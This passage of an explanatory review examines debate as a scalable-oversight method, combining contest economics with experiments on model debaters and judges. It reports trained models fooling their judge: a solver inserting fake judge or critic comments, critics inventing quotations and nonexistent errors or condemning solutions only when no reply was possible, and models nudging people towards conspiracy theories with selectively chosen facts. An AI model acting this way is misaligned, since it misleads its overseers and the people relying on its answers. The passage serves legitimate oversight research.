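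Only models judged these mixed matches. Human judges may protect a weak honest debater better, because they were more accurate in self-play, but they may also respond more strongly to skill. In a separate experiment, people judged debates with Claude 2.1 and with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the debaters. They were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, and their accuracy was almost the same for both models, even though model judges had rated the two 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them, so the table's percentages shouldn't be applied to human judges.

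### Where the truth advantage came from

Part of the judges' accuracy came from the software that checked quotations. When Khan and colleagues let debaters submit only quotations, judges became much more accurate, and when they allowed only arguments, accuracy fell below its level in the normal format. They expect that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right. A judge who has never seen the text would be unable to detect this.

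The honest side also has to find the passage that supports its answer. Stronger debaters used longer, genuine quotations, while weaker ones more often made quotations up or repeated them. In the debates that human judges got wrong, poor quotations from the correct debater played a part in 67%, and a failure to respond properly to the opponent played a part in 26%. Being right helps a debater who can find the supporting evidence, so the truth advantage is smallest for weak debaters, even though they need it most.

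A third part may disappear with further training. Models assigned the false answer often conceded, even when told not to, which Khan and colleagues attribute to RLHF. To reduce this, they reworked their prompts and chose tempting false answers. They also ranked debaters by how often they won, to avoid rewarding concessions. Any remaining reluctance to argue for the false answer made lying look harder than it is. A model trained to win, or one that is already deceptive, might not have this reluctance.

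### Questions with no hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. On the three where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, judges did better with debate than when answering alone. On the other six, when the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters, debate gave a small advantage or none.

This comparison gives a rough estimate of $t$. In the contest model, a debate between equals multiplies the judge's initial odds on the true answer by $t^r$. If the judge is no more accurate after the debate than before it, $t^r$ is close to 1, either because the arguments hardly favoured the truth ($t$ close to 1) or because the judge hardly responded to their quality ($r$ close to 0). Kenton and colleagues suspect the second explanation, because developers train models to answer questions directly far more than to assess debates. If $t$ is close to 1, almost any advantage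 in skill puts the dishonest side's case ahead, whereas if $r$ is close to 0, that advantage doesn't move the judge much either.

Earlier trials by Khan and colleagues had a similar outcome. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate was less accurate than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The judge could ignore the transcript and rely on its own knowledge. On mathematical and factual questions, the debater with the false answer also struggled to make a plausible case and often gave up. If honest debaters win because their opponents give up, they would lose that advantage against more capable liars.

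Kenton and colleagues tested a broader set of tasks and found that judges became more accurate as debaters got stronger, but by less than in earlier work. Choosing the best of several arguments had little effect on accuracy.

### Persuasion without an opponent

If an honest debater can't answer its opponent, the judge hears something close to a one-sided case. Studies of one-sided persuasion therefore indicate how much truth helps when refutation fails.

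*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Automated fact-checking in the first three experiments classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the honest side was nearly always the one arguing against the theory.

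| Model | Points towards the theory, when arguing for it | Points away from it, when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the columns is within the margin of error. The three newer models at the bottom moved people further in both directions than GPT-4o did, with no consistent advantage for the truth. GPT-5.2 was an exception because it mostly refused to promote the theories, and it lowered people's belief in them by 14 points even when instructed to argue for them.

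In the third row, the model was instructed to be accurate, so the dishonest side could no longer freely invent evidence. This cut persuasion towards the theories by about two-thirds and left persuasion against them roughly unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64% of the standard model's effect by selecting true facts and leaving out context. A checker that verifies each claim separately, like the one for quotations, would miss this kind of deception.

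Truth did help in some respects. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people in the first experiment moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. The proportion who would share a supportive post fell by 24 percentage points after people heard the case against the theory, and rose by no more than 9 points with any model after they heard the case in favour. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about falsehood when they share something. A judge who has to answer publicly for a verdict might be more careful too, though nobody in these experiments was judging a debate.

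Corrections worked well. After the conversations in favour of a theory, participants learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the dishonest side couldn't reply to the correction, and participants had been told who had lied, unlike a judge in a debate.

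Results with model judges also suggest that the truth advantage depends heavily on refutation. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges were 54% accurate in consultancy and 76% accurate in debate. Kenton and colleagues also ran a form of consultancy in which the consultant chose which answer to defend. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges became much better at rejecting its wrong choices. A weaker honest debater is likely to be worse at refutation.

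### Truth or sincerity?

In most of these experiments, debaters usually believe the true answer. Some of the measured advantage of arguing for the truth may therefore come from arguing sincerely, which Carro and colleagues found to be an advantage on questions of opinion and morality.

To establish what four models believed, researchers asked them each of 300 questions five times, then again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, leaving 145. The models then debated each other from both sides, with Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

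It's unclear why sincerity helped. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those *against* the model's own view as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. So sincere arguments didn't win by being better written, at least by GPT-5's standards. The judge may have favored them because it already shared many of the debaters' opinions, as models trained on similar data might, and not because of anything the debaters did.

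In one experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a debater chose which answer to defend. When it chose wrongly, its opponent was a copy of the same model, arguing for the truth without believing it. Judges still rejected the wrong answer far more often than when they heard no opponent. Sincerity can't explain this result, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that, on questions with known answers, being right helps even a debater who thinks it is wrong.

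### Giving one side more attempts

Arcadia Alignment tested unequal effort on tasks where a model has to produce a solution instead of defending one of two given answers. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, so they could calculate what would happen if either side chose the best of several attempts. Choosing the best attempt approximates reinforcement learning with less compute.

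When the proposer's solution is wrong, the proposer is the dishonest side, and choosing from more attempts makes it stronger. On the programming problems, this selection led to judge hacking when there was no critic, meaning that the proposer's solutions convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic that wrote just one critique removed the effect, even when the proposer chose from 20 solutions.

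The critic made fewer attempts but was the same underlying model, with the same ability to spot an error, so the result is weaker than a win for a weak honest debater over a strong liar. Arcadia Alignment also measured how often the selected solution was correct, which can rise even if the critic loses many individual debates. For the Lean proofs, letting the proposer reply to the critic increased the proposer's win rate but made its proofs less accurate.

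In one programming problem, the judge's verdict depended on whether the critic calculated a single value correctly. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point on a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$. The proposer guessed the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$, which matches the one example in the problem but is wrong. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic miscalculated the true value as 6 and so found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic calculated 4 and presented this as a counterexample, which lowered the judge's estimate to about zero.

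The correct value is 5. The first step always reaches a new endpoint. Each attempt to reach the other endpoint takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. So the winning critique was right that the formula fails, but its arithmetic was wrong, and the judge accepted it anyway. A dishonest critic could attack a correct solution with a miscalculation that looks just as precise.

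### How much of this tests unequal debaters directly

The truth advantage is clearly above 1 for reading questions with a hidden text and verified quotations. It is probably also above 1 for programming problems where one input can expose the flaw, although the evidence covers few questions. The experiments don't show that the advantage is large enough to offset a real gap in skill when a model judges debates about mathematics, logic or general knowledge. When no opponent argued the other side, people moved towards false conspiracy theories about as readily as away from them.

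There is much less evidence on weak honest debaters facing strong dishonest ones. Most of these experiments use copies of one model, and Carro and colleagues matched different models only on questions without a correct answer. Khan and colleagues' tournament used a Swiss system, which mostly paired debaters of similar strength. Only four of the 40 matches, all with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the weaker side, were so one-sided that the averages alone show the honest side winning less than 50% of the time. To measure this directly, researchers would need to do little more than deliberately pair mismatched debaters and report separate win rates for when the stronger and the weaker debater argues for the correct answer.

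## Why the weaker side may stop trying

A debater who will probably lose has less reason to work on a better case. Economists call the resulting fall in effort the discouragement effect. In the equilibrium of Tullock's contest, each side's effort is $rVp(1-p)$, where $V$ is the value of winning, $r$ measures how strongly effort affects the result, and $p$ is that side's chance of winning. The effect comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 in an even contest, 0.09 when one side wins nine times in ten, and almost zero when the result is nearly certain.

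### What one more unit of effort buys

If the prize is worth 100 units of effort and the judge has $r = 1$, two equally strong sides each put in 25 units. If one side is instead three times as strong, counting both skill and truth, and both still put in 25, the stronger side wins 75% of the time. One more unit of effort from either side would then raise its chance of winning by only 0.75 percentage points, which is worth 0.75 units. Both sides therefore cut back to 18.75 units, where the last unit of effort again adds one unit of expected winnings.

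*Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) gives a separate reason for each side to try less. The weaker side's effort does less to improve its chances, and the stronger side can keep the same chances with less effort. The table shows how large these effects become as the net strength ratio grows. That ratio is the stronger side's force per unit of effort divided by the weaker side's, so it equals $k/t$ when the dishonest side is stronger.

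| Net strength ratio | Weaker side wins | Each side spends | Weaker side's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25$V$ | 0.25$V$ |
| 3 | 25% | 0.19$V$ | 0.06$V$ |
| 9 | 10% | 0.09$V$ | 0.01$V$ |

Both sides cut their effort by the same proportion, so discouragement doesn't change who wins here, but it does change the cases the judge reads. When one side is three times as strong as the other, the weaker side's case has a quarter less force than it would against an equal. If the gap opened because the stronger side improved, its case has more than twice its former force, since tripling its strength outweighs the cut in effort.

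Whether inequality has made the contest less intense therefore depends on whether one measures effort or output. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the effect has no robust theoretical basis, partly because it depends so much on how a model introduces inequality. They also construct a tournament in which total effort rises as the players become less equal. Among the commonly used models, they find that only the one above, in which the two efforts always fall together, exactly fits the usual account of discouragement. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, is less sceptical and finds discouragement across a large family of contests with an element of luck, provided that both sides turn effort into results in the same way.

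The effect discourages whichever side is weaker, honest or not. If $t$ is greater than $k$, the dishonest side is weaker and has little reason to try.

### A perfectly sharp judge

A perfectly sharp judge turns the contest into an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their bids and the higher bid wins. Neither side can settle on a fixed effort, so in equilibrium both vary their effort at random. If the weaker side always put in 10 units of effort, the stronger would put in just enough to beat it. The weaker side would then do better to put in nothing, the stronger would drop to almost nothing, and the weaker could win with a little effort.

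The economists Arye Hillman and John Riley worked out that equilibrium in 1989. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, state it for bidders who value the prize differently, and show that differences in value can represent differences in ability. Their result implies that in a debate where both sides want the same prize $V$ and the net strength ratio is $s$, the stronger side picks its effort at random, with every amount between 0 and $V/s$ equally likely. The weaker side makes no effort with probability $1 - 1/s$, and otherwise picks any amount between 0 and $V$ with equal likelihood.

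At a ratio of 3, the weaker side spends nothing two-thirds of the time. If the prize is again 100, the weaker side will never spend more than 100, and the stronger side can match that with a third of the effort. The stronger side can therefore guarantee a win and a gain of 66.7 by spending 33.3. It will risk spending less only if a token effort gains as much on average. A token effort wins only when the weaker side spends nothing, so this must happen two-thirds of the time. The weaker side breaks even on average at every level of spending, so it loses nothing by not competing. When it does compete, it wins half the time, so it wins one debate in six overall, compared with one in four before a judge with $r = 1$. At a ratio of 9, it spends nothing 89% of the time and wins one debate in 18.

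A very sharp judge therefore draws the most spending from equal rivals and the least from unequal ones. Each side spends $V/2s$ on average. With a prize of 100, equals spend 50 each, twice what they would spend under a judge with $r = 1$. At a ratio of 9, each side spends only 5.6, compared with 9 under the less sharp judge. Any $r$ above 2 has the same effect, so the judge needn't be perfect.

If one side of a debate stays silent, the judge hears only the other side, as in a consultancy. At a ratio of 3, this would happen in two out of three debates, with the stronger side as the consultant. Khan and colleagues' model judges did little better than chance under those conditions.

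All this assumes that both sides know exactly how strong they are. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, drops that assumption by letting each bidder know only its own valuation of the prize. The result for small gaps is then reversed. When one of two equal bidders becomes slightly stronger, both spend more, because the weaker bidder may still value the prize more in a given contest. A very large gap still drives the weaker side's spending towards zero. Two models from different developers, meeting for the first time, would be in Kirkegaard's situation. Two models that have trained against each other for thousands of debates are much closer to knowing their relative strength, because their behaviour has adapted to their actual win rates.

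### How people respond to stronger opponents

The study economists usually cite is Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011), which compared professional golfers' scores on the same courses with and without Tiger Woods in the field, from 1999 to 2006. According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), which describes an earlier version, golfers needed about 0.8 more strokes over a four-round tournament when Woods played. The effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, and it was absent among lower-tier players, most of whom had no realistic chance of winning. Brown found no sign that the other golfers took bigger risks and concluded that they were trying less hard, although a few professionals who heard the results thought the problem was trying *too* hard.

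The finding has not held up well. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis and found that top-ranked players scored 0.87 strokes worse in the first round when Woods played. The figure fell to 0.68 when they added tournaments that Brown had left out. Golfers at the same event share weather and hole positions, so their scores rise and fall together. When the researchers accounted for this, the smaller first-round figure was only marginally significant and the effect over whole tournaments was not statistically significant. They also found no reliable effect on top competitors in women's golf or in men's and women's ski racing, though each sport had a comparably dominant star.

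Researchers disagree about whether golfers scored worse when they played alongside Woods. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008) estimates that they scored 0.46 strokes per round worse than normal between 1998 and 2001, but a 2009 study that Babington and colleagues cite found no such effect. Intimidation, if it was real, is also different from deciding to save effort.

Golf is also a poor model for debate, because a golfer who can't beat Woods can still play for second place, which pays 60% as much as first. A debate has two sides and one prize, so darts matches and laboratory contests are better guides. In both, mainly the weaker side responds to the difference in ability.

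In the darts matches Brox and Goller studied, a typical increase in the ability gap (one standard deviation) lowered the weaker player's score by about 0.75 points per three darts. This is a sizeable drop, since players in the same match usually differ by about 5 points. It appeared even when the gap was moderate. The stronger player's score rose by a little under 0.3 points.

March and Sahm had 192 students in Munich compete in pairs for a prize by buying lottery tickets. In some sessions, everyone got one ticket per point spent. In others, one student in each pair got two tickets per point. Tullock's model predicts that both members of an unequal pair will spend 11% less than equals do. With a prize of 1,000 points, equals spent 260 points on average, the stronger students spent 259, and the weaker ones spent 191, or 26.5% less than equals. At those averages, the weaker student would win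 27% of the time instead of the predicted 33%. With a prize of 200 points, the weaker students spent only 10% less than equals, and the stronger ones again spent about the same.

March and Sahm suggest that favourites feel they deserve to win and spend more to avoid disappointment. They also cite an experiment in which both sides cut back when one was four times as strong as the other, so favourites may not always persist.

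In a debate with several rounds, a side that falls behind in the first may give up in the second. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, tested something close to this with 180 students in Abu Dhabi. Pairs bid for a prize in two stages. The higher total won, and both students paid all their bids. In one version, each student saw the other's first bid before making the second. In theory, if one student leads by half the prize after the first stage, each should bid nothing in the second stage half the time. The equations fitted to this version imply that, with that lead and a laggard who had bid nothing in the first stage, the laggard stopped about 48% of the time and the leader about 15%. But roughly 18% of students stopped even when the first bids were equal, so the lead itself discouraged laggards less than the theory predicts. Students who had already spent more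 were also less likely to stop, although past spending should have made no difference.

### What effort means for a language model

A language model's effort consists of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it uses to reason and write, the number of candidate arguments it can choose from, and the amount of searching it does for evidence. Developers usually fix all of these in advance.

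Discouragement can return when developers penalize effort. If a model loses reward for every extra token and its arguments hardly ever change the verdict, training will push it to write less. A critic that learns to concede early in training may be responding to the same incentive. Developers can also become discouraged, since few would keep generating 32 candidates per argument if the extra ones almost never won a debate.

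A less visible kind of effort matters more in training, and that is learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many arguments, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This requires some attempts to do better than others. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. The average reward is then $p$, the win rate of whichever side is training, and the variance, which measures how much the rewards differ from one another, is

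$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

In the contest, effort depends on how much a slightly stronger case raises the chance of winning. A training algorithm adjusts the model according to the same gain, so when the gain is tiny, the average push towards better arguments is tiny too.

Many developers train models in batches of attempts at the same question and reinforce the attempts that score above the batch's average. If the weaker side loses all eight attempts in a batch, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. If its win rate is 1% and the attempts are independent, the probability of eight straight losses is $0.99^8$, or about 92%.

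| Win rate | Variance of the reward | Batches of eight with no win |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 92% |

Some training methods divide each score by the spread of scores in its batch, which gives a rare win a lot of weight but provides no training signal when all the scores are the same. Larger batches help, but at a 1% win rate, a batch needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of including at least one win.

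This problem can occur even when the overall win rate looks respectable. If the honest side always wins on half of the questions and always loses on the other half, it wins 50% of its debates, yet every batch consists of eight identical results. Rare wins can also reinforce the wrong behavior. If the honest side won debates on some question only because the judge accidentally reversed the verdict 1% of the time, training would reinforce whatever the honest side happened to write in those debates.

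The stronger side also has little to learn from. If it wins 99% of the time, 92% of its batches contain no loss. If both sides learn from verdicts at the same rate, both improve slowly and the gap between them stays the same. Training on verdicts alone would then not help a weak honest debater catch up, and the gap would widen if the stronger model also improved through other training.

To keep the weaker side trying, developers can base rewards on the judge's stated probability instead of the verdict. An argument that moves the judge from 1% to 2% then earns more than one that leaves the judge unmoved, even though both lose. Developers can also match the two sides more evenly, since odds closer to even would restore the reward signal.

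### A debater that never gives up

Once training is over, a model instructed to argue for an answer will normally do so whatever its odds, unlike a human contestant who might give up. Even a weak honest debater that is almost certain to lose will still write a full-length argument. The debaters that conceded in Khan and colleagues' debates did so because they were reluctant to defend false answers, not because they expected to lose.

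Because the weaker side keeps trying, the judge hears from both sides, but the stronger side keeps trying too. In the all-pay auction, a side with a third of its opponent's strength still wins one time in six, but only because the opponent sometimes spends very little. The weaker side never wins if both sides always fill the same word limit before a perfectly sharp judge.

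## Limits on length, speed and computation

Debate experiments usually limit how much each side can write. Economists call such a limit a cap and have studied caps mainly in lobbying, where rich interests can outspend poorer ones. A cap can protect a weak honest debater against only some kinds of strength in a dishonest opponent.

### A cap that makes both sides try harder

The standard result comes from Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998). Two lobbyists compete for a political prize, such as a government contract, in an all-pay auction, where the bigger spender wins but both pay. Suppose the prize is worth 3 to one lobbyist and 1 to the other. Without a cap, the weaker lobbyist usually stays out and wins one time in six, and together they spend 0.67 on average.

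Now suppose neither lobbyist may spend more than 0.4. The stronger one can then only tie a rival who spends the maximum. If a coin flip settles ties, the weaker lobbyist can spend 0.4 for an even chance at a prize worth 1, an average gain of 0.1. Spending less than the rival means certain defeat, so both spend 0.4, each wins half the time, and total spending rises to 0.8. Any cap between 1/3 and 1/2 raises the total. A cap below 1/3 lowers the total but still gives each side an even chance, and a cap between 1/2 and 1 changes neither the total nor the odds.

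Che and Gale saw this as a warning about campaign finance laws, because a cap could bring more money into politics and let the lobbyist who values the prize less win it more often. In a debate, a cap could help the honest side if that side is the weaker one. A cap also doesn't require the organiser to know which side is stronger, as a handicap would.

A cap raises total effort only if the judge always picks the more forceful case. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that it doesn't do so in lottery contests, which correspond to a judge with $r = 1$. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, found more generally that when the higher bid can lose, an organiser who wants the most total effort should set no cap. A cap still makes the two sides' chances of winning more equal. With $r = 1$ and the same two lobbyists, a cap of 0.4 raises the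 weaker one's chance from 25% to 37% and lowers total effort from 0.75 to 0.63. A cap of 0.25 or less makes their chances equal.

### Cheaper words and better words

In Che and Gale's model, a dollar has the same effect whoever spends it. The equivalent in debate is a debater who can produce arguments with a third of the effort, but whose arguments are no better word for word. A cap on length removes that debater's advantage because both sides end up writing the same amount.

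A more capable model may also write *better* words. If each of its words has three times the force, it needs only a third of the word limit to beat anything its rival can write, so the limit restrains only the weaker side. The table compares the two kinds of strength when the stronger side has a threefold advantage and the prize is worth 1 to the weaker side. The percentages are calculated from the mathematical models, not measured in experiments.

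| Stronger side's advantage | Judge | Weaker side wins, no cap | Cap of 0.4 | Cap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper words | Perfectly sharp | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| Cheaper words | $r = 1$ | 25% | 37% | 50% |
| Better words | Perfectly sharp | 17% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Better words | $r = 1$ | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The capability ratio $k$ combines two kinds of strength, because a stronger model can use the same computation to write more text, better text or both. A word limit removes only the advantage from writing more. If the stronger model wins by writing better text, a word limit doesn't help the weaker side when the judge has $r = 1$, and it leaves the weaker side much worse off when the judge is perfectly sharp.

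### When a cap erases the advantage of being right

Sometimes being right helps a debater mainly by giving them more to say, such as more supporting passages or more details that fit together. If this makes the honest side three times as strong as the dishonest side, a cap of 0.4 before a perfectly sharp judge cuts the honest side's chance of winning from 83% to 50%, which erases the advantage of being right.

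In other debates, being right makes each of the honest side's words more persuasive. In the debate about Teena, the honest side needed only the fact that the isotope conversation took place at dinner, so a tight limit would have hurt it little. If the threefold advantage works this way, the same cap raises the honest side's chance of winning from 83% to 97%.

The effect of a cap also depends on the judge's own leanings. In *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions*, Pastine and Pastine (2009) changed Che and Gale's model so that the politician prefers one lobbyist's policy, and the other lobbyist has to outspend the favoured one by a set margin to win. The favoured lobbyist then never needs to spend up to the cap. A tighter cap always helps that lobbyist, even if the preference is slight and the rival values the prize far more.

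Suppose the prize is worth 3 to the dishonest side and 1 to the honest side, and the judge leans towards the true answer by a margin of 0.1. Without a cap on spending, the dishonest side spends enough to overcome the margin, and the honest side wins one time in six. With a cap of 0.4, the honest side can guarantee a win by spending just over 0.3. Pastine and Pastine's formulas imply that the dishonest side then gives up 70% of the time and the honest side wins 97.5% of debates. If the judge leans towards the false answer by the same margin, the honest side wins only 2.5% under the same cap.

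Such extreme swings depend on a perfectly sharp judge, and a less sharp one would respond more gradually. But the direction of the effect makes sense, because the less the two sides can say, the more the verdict depends on what the judge already thought. Pastine and Pastine count this as a benefit because they want politicians to follow their own policy preferences instead of the money. In a debate, it helps only when the judge's first impression is right. Experimenters often choose false answers because people find them tempting, and on such questions a very tight limit would favour the liar.

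A judge with no opinion about the answer still needs a way to settle close debates. In Che and Gale's example, both sides always tie at the cap, so a coin flip decides every contest. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, showed that a somewhat looser cap produces more total effort if ties slightly favour the weaker side. Model judges break ties through biases such as a preference for the second speaker, and when word limits make debates closer, these biases decide more of them.

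### Expert persuaders against a slower AI

Language models write much faster than people, so comparing the two can test whether a cap removes the advantage of writing more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI persuader. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, had each done about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000 for coming first. The AI still moved people 4.6 percentage points further than these debaters did.

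The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers first tried to improve the humans by bringing 43 debaters back for eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching made no statistically significant difference, and the AI kept a lead of 4.1 points. Next, the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds. The AI then had no measurable lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

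The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had lied. Making more claims therefore helps a liar at least as much as an honest persuader, unless someone checks the claims.

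The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. According to the paper, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation but were as persuasive as an AI that made 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues changed speed and length together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. In a written debate, where both sides finish before the judge starts reading, speed should matter much less than length. The conversations were also about political opinions, with no opponent and no correct answer. They are good evidence that a cap can make unequal persuaders equally persuasive, but they don't show whether a cap helps the judge find the truth.

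### Training a critic with a word limit

In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve problems as "Alice" and to criticise the solutions as "Bob". The problems were similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition, and each had a correct answer. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not train. It solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

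The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. If six of them accepted Alice's answer, Alice earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure how often Alice was right and how closely the judge's verdicts followed the truth.

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments written as if by the judge or a nonexistent critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

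Adding a critic with no word limit shifted the advantage from Alice to Bob, who won on almost every problem by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, stating the limit in Bob's instructions and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. With these limits, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice no longer learned the tricks that had worked without a critic.

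| Training method | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate with limited critiques | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. That gap is less than five points, so the gain at the peak is only about two. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without the correct answers couldn't tell when it had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

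Accuracy was similar under all three word limits, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated again. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Alice's solutions had no word limit, so the cap was unequal, unlike the one in Che and Gale's model. The researchers had seen which role was winning and restricted that role. Their success fits the distinction between producing words more easily and producing better ones, because much of Bob's advantage came from length.

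Telling Bob to be honest helped much less than the limit did. In some runs, Bob's prompt described an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a Bob told to find the strongest evidence against Alice. It pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. With the standard judge, these quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight verdicts.

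In early experiments, Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that didn't learn during training. Debate with these critics did no better than training with the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They infer that the critic has to improve along with the solver. These runs are the closest the experiment came to a debate in which only one side gets stronger.

### A weaker judge and a third turn

A word limit helps less when the judge also falls for short lies, such as a made-up quotation, which fits easily into 100 words. To test this, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob then turned to bluffing, and easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem.

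Giving Alice a rebuttal helped when the judge was weakened. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed more accurate with three turns than with two, and more accurate with two than with one. Alice's accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it nearly matched the accuracy that the normal judge achieved with two turns. The normal judge gained nothing from a third turn because its verdicts were already staying accurate.

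In her rebuttals, Alice learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had in the two-turn version. With a weak judge, the chance to answer a short lie helped where the word limit alone did not.

### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes clumsily, as in a solution that included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the normal runs, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

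The researchers also told Bob, the critic, to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. Throughout training, Bob claimed to find arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge kept believing him. Training stopped the solver from lying because lying made it lose, but Bob kept lying because his lies often won.

Alice improved about as much as it did against a normal Bob, even though the verdicts were worse, because training depends on how a solution scores compared with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob's bluffs lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The verdicts would badly mislead anyone who relied on them, but correct solutions would still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. A dishonest critic does the most damage to training when its lies work better against correct solutions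 than against wrong ones.

These tests are mild, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A model instructed to mislead differs from one that has learned to deceive and has its own reasons to continue.

### Why another team's critics hacked the judge

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

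Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems, most of which their model could already solve before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, to leave it room to improve. The problems Kenton and colleagues used were hard enough that their model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions.

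Problem difficulty matters because an honest critic needs errors to find. If nearly every solution is correct, a critic who reports only real errors almost always loses, and its main way to earn a reward is to raise false objections. On harder problems, more solutions contain errors, so the critic can win by reporting them. In Wells and colleagues' debates, most solutions were correct, so the dishonest side was usually the critic, which also spoke last.

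The experiments also differed in their models, judges and training methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Wells and colleagues reported detailed results from only one training run of each version. Their experiment would be easy to repeat with harder problems, or with a rebuttal at the end, to see whether the critic still learns to bluff.

### What a short critique leaves out

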